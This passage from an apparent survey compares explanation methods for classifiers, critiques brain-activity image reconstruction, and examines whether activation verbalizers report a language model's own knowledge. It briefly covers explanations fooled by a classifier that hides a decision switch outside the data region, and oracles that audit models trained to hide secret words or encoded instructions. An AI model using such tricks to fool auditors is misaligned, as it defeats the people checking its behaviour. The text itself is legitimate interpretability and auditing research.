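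The theory behind SHAP defined Shapley values in the on-manifold way. Because these are hard to compute, the SHAP software approximated them by assuming that features were independent, which gives the interventional values. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional values were already the right quantity. Interventional values remain the common choice in practice, according to *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026).

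The other argument for leaving the manifold is that real inputs may leave it too. In the bank's manipulated classifier, an applicant who pays less tax than the rule predicts, by just 0.01 on the bank's scale, gains 10 points, enough to outweigh gender and secure the loan. The enormous weights on income and taxes therefore accurately describe the manipulated classifier, though they are misleading about how it treats applicants who follow the tax rule. They would be valuable to anyone worried about fraud or a change in the tax rate, because they show a weakness that the projected explanation hides completely.

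The same applies to a medical classifier trained on scans where every diseased one has the hospital's stamp and no healthy one does. The stamp and the disease are like Janzing and colleagues' two equal features, and an on-manifold explanation cannot show which one the classifier uses. The difference becomes visible when a second hospital sends scans without stamps.

For images, some definitions rule out this kind of finding. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, define a counterfactual as an input that is close to the original, gets the target label and has a probability of at least $\epsilon$ under the distribution of real data. An adversarial example meets the same conditions except that its probability is at most $\epsilon$. They include the probability condition because, in their view, only a realistic edit can show a person a meaningful change.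 They call this condition fidelity, meaning fidelity to the data, whereas Altmeyer and colleagues call an explanation faithful when it matches what the classifier has learned.

That is a good reason for someone who wants to understand an ordinary decision. But nobody knows the true distribution of images, so Vaeth and colleagues use a generator's distribution instead. A feature that has low probability under the generator, such as a rare stamp, then counts as adversarial even if real scans have it.

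The experiments on both sides are weaker evidence than they appear, because each uses a standard of correctness that favours its own answer. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and took the correct value of a feature to be its weight times its distance from the average. The interventional Shapley value of a linear model equals that product by definition, so the test was almost certain to favour it. Frye and colleagues based the correct explanation of an outlier on how they had generated the data, rather than on how the detector worked.

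Another of Frye and colleagues' results clearly illustrates the objection to their own position. They show that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its on-manifold values come to describe how well each feature predicts the label. To confirm this, they trained a random forest on ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had used LSD. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. These gains agreed with the original forest's on-manifold values. Training other models on the same data can therefore largely reproduce the explanation of a good model, so the explanation contains little that is specific to that model.

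### Filling hidden regions with a generator

For images, leaving out a feature means hiding part of the picture. Traditional methods replace the hidden part with grey, noise or a blur. An inpainter, a generator trained to complete pictures with missing regions, can fill it with something realistic instead, which allows the on-manifold calculation to be applied to pixels.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) shows why one might want explanations to stay close to real data. A classifier assigned a probability of 0.832 to the correct class for a photograph of a freight car. When the explanation method greyed out patches of the background and left the car in view, the probability fell to 0.003. With the background inpainted instead, it was 0.898. Across 200 photographs that LIME had partly greyed out, the classifier assigned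 about a fifth of the results to just three classes (jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom), responding more to the grey shapes than to the photographs.

Inpainting also distorts explanations, as the face example shows. Suppose we hide the hair and fill it in from the wrinkles. The filled-in greyness averages 0.8, so the output falls only from 1 to 0.8, and hair seems to contribute 0.2. Keeping only the wrinkles and filling in the hair also gives 0.8, so wrinkles seem nearly sufficient. A method that deletes regions therefore understates the importance of anything the generator can predict from the rest of the picture, and a method that preserves regions overstates the importance of anything from which the generator can predict the rest. The on-manifold Shapley value averages the two kinds of test, giving 0.6 for hair (the mean of 1 and 0.2) and 0.4 for wrinkles (the mean of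 0.8 and 0).

One version of FIDO, the method in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018), looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier's output high while an inpainter fills in the rest of the image. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, it highlighted part of the net around the fish. Chang and colleagues infer that the net matters to the classifier. This may be right, since a classifier could learn to associate nets with a fish that is often photographed in them. But the highlighted pixels also determine what the inpainter draws, so FIDO could have selected the net because it helped the inpainter produce an image that kept the classifier's output high.

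Agarwal and Nguyen found direct signs of this kind of interference. When they kept a bird and used the inpainter to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks there. They therefore used deletion, where the inpainter replaces the bird with something that fits the background, as it was trained to do. They added the inpainter to three existing methods: sliding a patch across the image, LIME, and MP2, their simplified version of a method that finds the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the classifier's confidence.

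The table shows results on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with the usual filling first and inpainting second. Lower is better on all three measures. Localization error is the share of images in which a box drawn around the highlighted region misses the labelled object. The deletion score measures how much of the class probability remains as the highlighted pixels are removed. The saliency score is low when a small crop around the highlighted region is enough for the classifier to recognize the class.

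| Method | Localization error | Deletion score | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% / 38.95% | 0.200 / 0.177 | 0.377 / 0.312 |
| LIME | 28.05% / 26.55% | 0.136 / 0.117 | 0.119 / 0.116 |
| MP2 | 24.4% / 24.03% | 0.153 / 0.131 | 0.089 / 0.054 |

The gains from inpainting are consistent but mostly small. A box around the entire image does about as well at localization as the inpainted sliding patch. Simplifying the original version of MP2 lowered its localization error by five percentage points, while adding the inpainter lowered it by less than half a point.

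The scores are also poorly suited to the question. A low localization error shows that a heatmap covers the object, but if the classifier relies on the net, an accurate heatmap should cover the net. The deletion score sets pixels to zero, so it tests the inpainting methods on the kind of unrealistic image they were meant to avoid.

Other measurements were mixed. Agarwal and Nguyen removed birds from 1,000 photographs in four ways and tested whether another classifier could identify the bird. It was right for 26.4% of the blurred images, 13.3% of the grey ones, 8.9% of the inpainted ones and 4.4% of those with random noise. Noise removed the evidence best, though it looks nothing like a photograph. LIME's heatmaps vary with the random choice of regions to hide. Inpainting made them more stable on average, but ordinary LIME was often more stable for photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

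A grey patch entirely outside the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while an inpainted patch changed it by 0.04. Agarwal and Nguyen treat the difference as an artifact of the grey, but some of it could reflect the classifier's use of the background. If a classifier uses the grass around a lawn mower, covering some of the grass with grey removes evidence, but an inpainter fills the hole with more grass and the probability barely changes.

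All of this assumes that the generator has learned the correlations correctly. If it had exaggerated the correlation between hair and wrinkles to 0.95, the on-manifold values would be 0.525 and 0.475 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. Frye and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder by using it to fill in missing answers in the drug survey, where they could also compute the true distribution. When they predicted the forest's output from a subset of the answers, the mean squared error was 0.0634 with the interventional filling, 0.0536 with the autoencoder and 0.0436 with the true distribution. Even with just ten yes-or-no features, the autoencoder achieved only about half of the possible improvement. A network trained directly to predict the output from partial inputs reached 0.0441, but it has to be retrained for every model.

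### Attempts at a settlement

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither interventional Shapley values, which are true to the model, nor on-manifold Shapley values, which are true to the data, are right in general. They test each kind on an application they think suits it.

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues used a model that predicts which borrowers will default. They changed each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the feature the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because for some applicants the on-manifold ranking put features that the model hardly uses near the top. In the other experiment, they took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted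 a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. On-manifold values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to the genes the model had left out.

The gene experiment also shows a way to avoid the choice. When Chen and colleagues fitted a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, interventional values recovered more of the true genes than they had with the sparse model. Fitting this model took seconds, while the on-manifold calculation took six hours. So a researcher who wants to learn about the data can train a suitable model and explain it faithfully, instead of using the explanation to compensate for what the model leaves out.

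On-manifold values can also change with the analyst's list of features to explain, even when the model stays the same, which matters in audits. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from four features, including age and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received credit even though it was not an input to the model, and the credit for the other features shrank.

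Chen and colleagues hope that describing inputs by independent factors will remove the conflict, because any combination of those factors is realistic. A generator's latent code seems to provide such factors, but two generators can produce the same faces from different independent codes, and the explanation depends on which one we use. In one generator, the first number sets the hair and the second adds any wrinkling that the hair does not predict. In the other, the first number sets the wrinkles and the second adds any greyness that the wrinkles do not predict. For the person at $(1, 1)$, the first generator's hair number receives all the attribution. With the second generator, the wrinkle number receives 0.8 and the number for the remaining greyness receives 0.2. This disagreement now comes from the design of the generator, where it is harder to notice. Averaging the two answers gives the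 on-manifold values, 0.6 for hair and 0.4 for wrinkles.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes and colleagues, 2020) takes a third position and argues that the answer depends on how the features cause one another. If education raises income and a lender's model reads only income, education gets credit because changing it would change income and therefore the output. Wrinkles would get no credit in our example, because ageing causes both wrinkles and grey hair, and smoothing the skin would not darken the hair. This matches how people usually think about influence, but it requires a causal diagram of the features, which nobody has for the pixels of a photograph.

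Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a compromise. Their method, ManifoldShap, draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, as in the interventional calculation, and then discards every combination that falls outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}].$$

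The notation $do(X_S = x_S)$ means setting the features by hand instead of observing them.

Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on the model $f = x_1$, using two features with a correlation of 0.85. On-manifold values ranked the unused feature first for more than 30% of 500 points, close to the 32% the formulas predict. Interventional values never ranked it first, and ManifoldShap did so for 4% of points. The researchers then changed the model so that it also used the second feature, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. Interventional values now ranked that feature first for more than half of the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

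The result of this compromise depends on how much of the data the region holds. In the face example, suppose we fix the wrinkles at 1 and draw the hair at random. Discarding unrealistic faces removes those with very dark hair, which raises the average greyness and gives wrinkles some credit. The values are about 0.91 for hair and 0.09 for wrinkles if the region holds 99.9% of the data, and about 0.74 and 0.26 if it holds 90%. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter region protects better against manipulation but reflects the causal contributions less accurately.

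They also repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on the defendants' records. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked a decoy feature first. But the defence used the same region as the attack, so a developer who hid the switch at a different boundary, partly inside $\mathcal{Z}$, might have more success.

Recent papers do not agree on one definition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional values for debugging and finding mechanisms, and on-manifold values for measuring predictive importance. It also recommends that every paper state which one it computes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses both in its test for unequal treatment on US census data. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses on-manifold values to avoid implausible inputs. It fills in missing features without a generator, taking them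 from the training examples that are most similar on the known features, so each set of filled-in values comes from a real record. Wrinkles would still receive credit for the effect of grey hair, because the most similar real faces have both.

Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated a third variant as the clearest. This variant draws each missing feature independently of the others, which produces even less realistic inputs than the interventional version. The paper suggests that people find explanations easier to follow when they describe only the model. The rating does not show that the explanations are accurate, but it is evidence against the assumption that people need realistic inputs to understand an explanation, at least for tables of named features.

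### Explaining the data without a classifier

He and Gori's classifier-free method, which swaps the factors that distinguish two sets of medical images, is true to the data by design. They nevertheless evaluated it as a method for explaining classifiers, by measuring how often its edits changed the label assigned by a network that was not used to make them. On brain scans, 95.3% of the edits that added a tumour changed the label, as did 91.4% of those that removed one. The corresponding figures for DiME, which follows the classifier's gradient at every step, were 94.7% and 74.1%.

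Like the image editor that makes people smile, a method can therefore change an accurate classifier's decisions without any information about that classifier, and at least as reliably as a guided method. The same edits could change the decisions of two accurate classifiers even if one relies on a tumour's outline and the other on its brightness. An auditor would then learn what the classifiers have in common but nothing about how they differ.

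The few edits that fail to change the label may be more informative about the classifier than those that succeed. When a scan shows a convincing new tumour and the label stays the same, either the edit lacks something that real tumours have or the classifier depends on something other than the tumour. Classifier-guided methods tend to hide such cases because they keep changing the image until the label flips.

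Leaving out the classifier gives only limited protection against its shortcuts, because classifiers learn shortcuts from data. If most of the scans with tumours came from a hospital that stamps its images, the stamp would help distinguish them from the scans without tumours, and the method would probably swap it along with the tumour. He and Gori concede that, without strong assumptions, the data do not determine a unique separation into shared and distinguishing factors, and that their method cannot discover causes. An edit that adds both a stamp and a tumour would accurately show how the two sets of scans differ, but it would not show which of these features the disease produces or which a given classifier uses.

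## How much of an image reconstructed from brain activity comes from the generator?

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they use a brain scan to reconstruct the picture a person saw. The brain takes the place of the target classifier, and the reconstruction again depends on both the brain and the generator. But the generator's share is easier to measure here because the experimenters know which picture the person saw. They can compare each reconstruction with the original, then scramble the scans and see how much worse the reconstructions get.

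*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. A translator, often a linear regression, converts the voxel values into latent features, the numbers that a trained network would compute from the picture the person saw. A generator then turns these features into an image.

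They tested two such methods: StableDiffusionReconstruction (by Takagi and Nishimoto) and Brain-Diffuser (by Ozcelik and VanRullen). Both decode some of the predicted features into a rough draft of the picture. A diffusion model then redraws the draft, guided by predicted CLIP features that describe the picture's content. Both methods were trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs.

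### Forty kinds of photograph

Shirakawa and colleagues reproduced Brain-Diffuser's good results on this dataset, then tried both methods on Deeprecon, a smaller dataset whose test photographs come from different categories than its training photographs. The reconstructions still looked realistic but resembled the test pictures much less. Even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic image that looked very different from the shape.

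An older method, iCNN, did well on both datasets. It adjusts an image until a recognition network's response to it matches the features predicted from the scan, much as Nguyen and colleagues adjusted an image to activate a neuron. The comparison may favour iCNN somewhat, because the laboratory that developed it also collected Deeprecon to test it.

One reason for the failure is that the Natural Scenes Dataset is less varied than its size suggests. The CLIP features of its captions form only about 40 clusters, and a single word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis", describes the photographs in each. The test photographs fall into the same clusters as the training photographs, and many closely resemble a training photograph, even in layout. A translator can therefore do well by recognizing the cluster.

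Two experiments suggest that this is mostly what the CLIP translator does. In the first, Shirakawa and colleagues compared the features predicted from a scan with the true features of the photograph the person had seen and of 8,859 photographs from the training set. The photograph the person had seen was almost never the closest match, while the features that iCNN uses had moderate success. In the second, they removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training data and checked whether the translator could still place skiing photographs in it. Accuracy fell sharply for every cluster, often to 0%, which is below the 2.5% expected from guessing.

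The mathematics of linear regression helps explain this. For any scan, the predicted features are a weighted sum of the training features,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i m_i\, y_i,$$

and the scan affects only the weights $m_i$. If the training features $y_i$ form a few tight clusters, these sums stay close to the space that the cluster centres span, whatever the scan contains. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In simulations, they could prevent it by adding more clusters without adding more training data, so the variety of the photographs seems to matter more than the number of scans.

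### Convincing pictures from scrambled scans

Shirakawa and colleagues also ran StableDiffusionReconstruction on scans that contained no information about the test photographs, which they made by shuffling each voxel's values separately across the photographs. Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five images per photograph and presented the one most similar to it. When Shirakawa and colleagues selected images the same way, the shuffled scans also yielded convincing reconstructions.

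Choosing the generated image closest to the photograph uses information from the photograph itself. Suppose each generated image falls at random into one of 40 equally common clusters. A single attempt then matches the photograph's cluster 2.5% of the time, but at least one of five attempts matches it about 12% of the time. Of 1,000 test photographs, about 120 would get a matching image by chance, more than enough to fill a figure in a paper.

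The published examples were selected, so we can't tell from them how often scrambled scans produce good reconstructions. They do show that a page of good reconstructions is weak evidence unless we know how the researchers chose them. Takagi and Nishimoto later switched to choosing images at random, and Brain-Diffuser's developers did not use their earlier selection method.

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) conclude that a control has to repeat the entire procedure, including any selection. A control that only removes the brain signal and generates one image per photograph would understate how often good pictures appear by chance. They also explain why realism is weak evidence that a reconstruction reflects the scan. In their illustrative figures, a reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time if it reflects the scan and 90% of the time if it doesn't, so seeing a realistic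 picture should multiply the odds that it does by only 1.06. Being able to pick the right photograph out of 100 from the reconstruction is much stronger evidence. This might happen 90% of the time for a genuine reconstruction and 1% of the time for a spurious one, which would multiply the odds by 90.

### The scan does contribute

People can usually tell which reconstruction belongs to which photograph. In an experiment reported in *MindEye2* (2024), 58 raters matched a photograph to one of two reconstructions, one made from the scan for that photograph and the other made by the same method from a scan for a different photograph. They chose correctly 97.82% of the time. Both reconstructions came from the same generator, so its prior cannot explain this result.

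However, a method can do this well by getting only the category right. Shirakawa and colleagues consider a test set with $k$ equally common categories. If a reconstruction contains no information beyond the category, a comparison within a category is a coin toss, while a comparison between categories succeeds with some probability $q$. The expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{k} \cdot 0.5 + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)\, q.$$

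With perfect recognition of categories ($q = 1$), this gives 75% for two categories and 98.75% for 40, the latter slightly more than MindEye2 achieved. The real clusters differ in size, which would lower the figure a little. So the raters' success is strong evidence that the scan determines what kind of scene appears, but weak evidence that the particular giraffe in the picture came from the scan.

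### A floor, a ceiling and a bottleneck

To test the generators alone, Shirakawa and colleagues gave them the true features of each photograph instead of features decoded from brain activity. A generator that can't recover the photograph from perfect features will not recover it from a noisy scan. Both diffusion-based methods returned images with similar content that did not look much like the originals, while iCNN's images resembled them closely. The features Brain-Diffuser uses for its rough draft were enough to recover the photograph well. The resemblance was lost in the later stage, when the diffusion model redraws the draft to fit the CLIP features.

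*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same test to set a ceiling on the score a method could reach. It also proposes a floor, which is the method's score when random numbers replace the scans in both training and use. The table shows approximate values for Brain-Diffuser. Higher is better on all four measures, and the first two use trained networks to compare the images.

| Similarity to the photograph | Floor (no brain signal) | Ceiling (perfect features) |
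|---|---|---|
| CLIP (content) | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| DreamSim (perceived similarity) | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| SSIM (local structure) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 |

A CLIP similarity of 0.6 is only 30% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. On SSIM, where identical images score 1, Brain-Diffuser reaches only 0.3 even with perfect features. Mayo and colleagues note that most earlier papers report no floor.

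They also measured how much of the scan a method needs. Before translation, they compressed the roughly 14,000 voxels of the visual cortex into $L$ numbers, using a linear map trained together with the translator. With $L = 50$, Brain-Diffuser kept 75% of its full performance on DreamSim, 89% on pixel correlation, 95% on CLIP and 100% on SSIM. Those 50 numbers were partly redundant, since about 16 dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance, compared with 2,257 dimensions for the original scans.

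Mayo and colleagues conclude that the generator's prior supplies many of the details. This is plausible, but the bottleneck is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Each of the 50 numbers can combine information from the entire visual cortex, and many of the 2,257 dimensions may be noise. Pope and colleagues also estimated that fewer than 50 numbers can describe an ImageNet photograph, though a linear map may not find such an efficient code. The high floor and the failed recovery test are more direct evidence that the generator adds details of its own.

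The bottleneck does show that these methods gain little from the rest of the scan. A method that made better use of the brain signal would keep improving as $L$ grew. The experiment also gives some idea of what the scan supplies. Brightness, contrast and edge strength could be read from very small bottlenecks, while the class of the main object became easier to identify as the bottleneck widened.

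### Imagined pictures

The measurements get harder when people imagine a picture instead of looking at one. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review by Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), every reconstruction scored against an image was compared with a picture the participant had memorized beforehand. That picture may differ from what the participant imagined. *AVID* (2026) adds that this design makes it hard to separate imagination from traces of having seen the picture.

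Zhang and colleagues propose a control that measures dependence on the brain signal. It runs the finished method on the scan from a different trial, keeping the generator and its random noise the same, and records how far the score drops:

$$\Lambda = \mathbb{E}[\text{score with the right scan}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score with a mismatched scan}].$$

Dividing $\Lambda$ by the amount by which the original score exceeds chance gives the share of the success that depends on the right scan. This share varies with the choice of mismatched scan. Suppose a method identifies the right picture in 90% of pairs, where chance is 50%. If its accuracy falls to 50% with scans from randomly chosen other pictures, all of its success depends on the scan. But if accuracy falls only to 85% when the scans come from other pictures in the same category, one eighth of its success depends on anything more specific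 than the category. Zhang and colleagues present this as a diagnostic that nobody has yet validated on independent data.

Published results suggest that a generator can keep producing pictures when the brain contributes almost nothing to them. Zhang and colleagues compiled tests in which raters compared each reconstruction with one that the same method had made from a different brain pattern. MindEye2's accuracy fell from 83.05% for seen pictures to 56.96% for imagined ones, and for imagined simple shapes it was 50.21%, no better than guessing. The accuracy of MIRAGE, a newer method, fell only from 84.22% to 78.30%. The two methods scored almost the same on seen pictures, so a high score there doesn't guarantee that a method can use a weaker signal.

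The scoring can also hide how weak the signal is. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a published method for reconstructing imagined pictures, which fits its images to CLIP features predicted from the scan. When they used only those features, the images looked quite different from the targets. The method still identified the right picture in about 75% of pairs when measured by CLIP features, but it was close to chance when measured by pixel correlation. The CLIP measure is circular, much like ECCCo's faithfulness score, because it scores the images on the features they were made to match.

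Few studies report the checks that would reveal such problems. Zhang and colleagues examined ten studies of mental imagery and found none that reported a recovery test or the overlap between training and test pictures. The only study that fully reported a control for the brain signal classifies electrical recordings and doesn't generate images. Five others reported one in part. Some newer studies of pictures and videos that people viewed directly test how the reconstruction depends on the brain data. For example, *Neurons++* (2026) alters the scans and removes data from individual brain regions to see how the reconstruction changes.

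### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

The correlations a generator has learned can make a reconstruction more accurate. If someone looked at a photograph of a lawn mower, a generator that adds grass will usually be right, and the similarity score will rise even if the scan contained no information about the grass. The score therefore measures how well the brain signal and the prior together predict the photograph, not what the signal contains. In an explanation of a classifier that ignores grass, the same addition would be an error.

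A counterfactual also has no true picture to compare it with. Someone who imagines a face has a particular face in mind, even if nobody else can see it. But many different edits to a photograph could validly make a classifier label it "smiling", and no single one is the true edit. We can still test whether the generator reproduces the unedited photograph, and we can remove the classifier to obtain a floor. But we can't compute a ceiling, because that would require features from a true edited image, and none exists.

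A classifier, however, is much easier to test than a brain. Brain scans are slow and noisy, so researchers average several for each imagined picture. A classifier returns its exact output for as many edited images as we like, including the same lawn mower with and without the grass.

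## Do language models that describe activations report their own knowledge?

In activation verbalization, one language model, the verbalizer, describes the activations of another, the target model. Like an image generator, the verbalizer can add information that isn't in the activations. It has learned from a great deal of text what is usually true and how sentences are usually written, and this knowledge acts as a generative prior. Suppose the target has just read "United States" and we ask the verbalizer which currency the country uses. If the verbalizer can recover only the country's name from the activations, it can still answer "dollar" from its own knowledge, so its answer doesn't show whether the target knows the currency.

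### From activations to sentences

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a list of activations for each token at each layer. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, take the list for the last token of a text and insert it at one position in the verbalizer's prompt, which might be "The name of the city is". The verbalizer then continues the prompt as though it had computed those activations itself. This requires no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target.

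*LatentQA* instead trains the verbalizer to answer open-ended questions about activations. In a typical training example, the target's prompt contains an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the verbalizer has to describe the assistant's tone from the activations alone. The training method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), gives the verbalizer the activations of every token at one layer.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broaden this training to about a million examples. They add yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the verbalizer predicts the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. They put placeholder tokens in the verbalizer's prompt and change its activations at each placeholder from $h$ to

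$$h' = h + \|h\| \, \frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $v$ is the target's activation. The rescaling gives $v$ the same length as $h$, so the verbalizer can accept activations from different layers without further adjustment.

### Answering without the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether verbalizers draw on the target's knowledge. The paper defines privileged information as information that we can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Li and colleagues began with a benchmark from earlier papers that asks for facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the constellation a star belongs to. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in the first 20 tokens.

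The baseline was an ordinary copy of the model that received the original text and the question, but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. For Ministral 8B, the averages were 68% for the baseline, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

Even Patchscopes is scored leniently. The method inserts the activation into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn, producing one answer per layer, and the benchmark counts a success if any answer is right, much like choosing the best of five brain reconstructions. When Li and colleagues used a single source layer and a single insertion point, accuracy at identifying athletes' sports fell from 73% to 16%.

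LIT isn't given the text, so it must get at least the athlete's name from the activations. But the benchmark can't show whether LIT also gets the sport from them or supplies it from its own knowledge.

To test how well the questions could be answered from the name alone, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations (text inversion). They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same questions. When the inversion model received the activations of all tokens, this procedure averaged 64%, the same as LIT, although LIT did better on athletes' sports and positions. Reading the input and then answering from general knowledge is therefore enough to explain LIT's overall score.

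Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, turn this procedure into a method. One model reconstructs the text, and a separate model that has no access to the activations answers questions about it. Users can at least read the reconstruction to see what the answer was based on. But this design aims to recover the text the target model read, which we usually already have.

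### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues then trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies and interviews about invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a home country and a favourite food. The verbalizer received the target's activations for prompts containing a person's name and had to answer questions about that person.

In the first version of the data, the attributes fit the names, so someone with a Brazilian-sounding name probably comes from Brazil. The second version shuffles the attributes among the people, and the third replaces names and attributes with made-up words. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes.

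| Attributes | Text only, no activations | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up words | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT named the right country for 72% of people when the country fit the person's name and for 3% when it didn't. When the verbalizers received activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. Patchscopes' 12% comes mostly from sports and board games, which have few common answers, so one of its many attempts is likely to be right by luck.

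In the opposite arrangement, Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on the made-up facts and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama model that had never been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer should therefore have reported none of those facts.

| Which model had learned the made-up facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 35% | 24% |
| Verbalizer only | 37% | 27% |

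Training the target on the facts made no visible difference when the verbalizer had been trained on them. Some of the accuracy in the last two rows must come from guessing, though, because Li and colleagues allowed at most ten possible answers per attribute in those experiments. A verbalizer that had learned only the list of answers would be right at least 10% of the time. The zeros in the first row come from a harsh test, because a correct answer required the verbalizer to produce a made-up word it had never seen.

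The verbalizer may also have failed partly because the activations lacked information about the made-up attributes. A model can store a fact in its weights without recalling it when it reads a name. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to predict the attributes, and it averaged only 25%.

Low accuracy can also hide a real contribution from the activations. Once a verbalizer has recovered the name, an ideal one would weigh each possible answer $a$ according to

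$$p(a \mid h, \text{name}) \propto p(a \mid \text{name}) \; p(h \mid a, \text{name}),$$

where the first factor is its own expectation and the second is the evidence in the activations $h$. Suppose the target has learned that Maria Silva is Norwegian. From the name alone, the verbalizer gives Brazil a probability of 60% and Norway 1%. Even if the activations favour Norway by 20 to 1, Brazil remains three times as probable, and the verbalizer says "Brazil".

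Something similar happens with yes-or-no questions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that activation oracles based on the Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But 83% of the time, it leaned more strongly towards "Yes" for a sycophantic case than for a non-sycophantic one. The bias towards "No" affects every case alike, so comparing cases removes it.

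A good test therefore needs a fact that is in the target's activations but not in the input text or the verbalizer's own knowledge. If the fact isn't in the activations, we learn little from a failure. We also learn little from a success if the verbalizer could have drawn the fact from the text or its own knowledge.

A verbalizer that is unrelated to the target model, rather than a copy of it, can still report its own knowledge, because it has also learned that Americans use dollars. It may also be unable to use the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations, accuracy on currencies was 0%, compared with 79% when Llama described its own. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results across model families with an adapter trained for each target. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's advantage in describing itself doesn't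 imply introspection, because a copy already represents information in the same way as the target, while an unrelated model must first learn a translation.

### Planted secrets

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes, using their own version of the data. They trained each oracle only on the original model, then applied it to a copy that had learned about the invented people. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. Many attributes were shared by only three to five of the 100 people, so repeating one answer would usually score about 3% to 5%. The names didn't indicate the attributes, so some of the target's knowledge evidently reached the oracle through the activations. But the oracle still got most answers wrong, even though the targets answered over 80%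 of open-ended questions correctly.

Their other evidence comes from models trained to keep secrets. In one set of 20 models, each gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. This meets all three conditions, because the word is not in the prompt, the oracle had no other information about which word a given model was hiding, and its success shows that the activations contained some trace of the word.

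In another task, the target receives a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The oracle scores 59%, against 52% for the best earlier method. This is weaker evidence of privileged information because the instruction is in the input, so a verbalizer that recovered the encoded text might decode it without the target's help.

Another of their experiments used subtraction to reduce the influence of the input text. They ran the same prompt through a model before and after it was trained on risky financial advice, and gave the oracle only the difference between the two sets of activations. Much of what the two sets share, including information about the prompt, should cancel out. The oracle's description helped an auditing agent identify finance as the subject of the extra training. The average score over several such models was 2 out of 5, which is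 the score for identifying the subject, and an older method did equally well.

Oracles rarely answer "I don't know", so researchers have looked for ways to tell good answers from guesses. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for each secret word ten times. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of the ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, also found that agreement among twenty answers gave the best calibrated confidence for free-text answers.

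Agreement works well here because, without evidence, nothing would lead an oracle to answer "moon" rather than "cloud". It would work less well for Maria Silva, since an oracle that relies on her name will answer "Brazil" every time.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the activations

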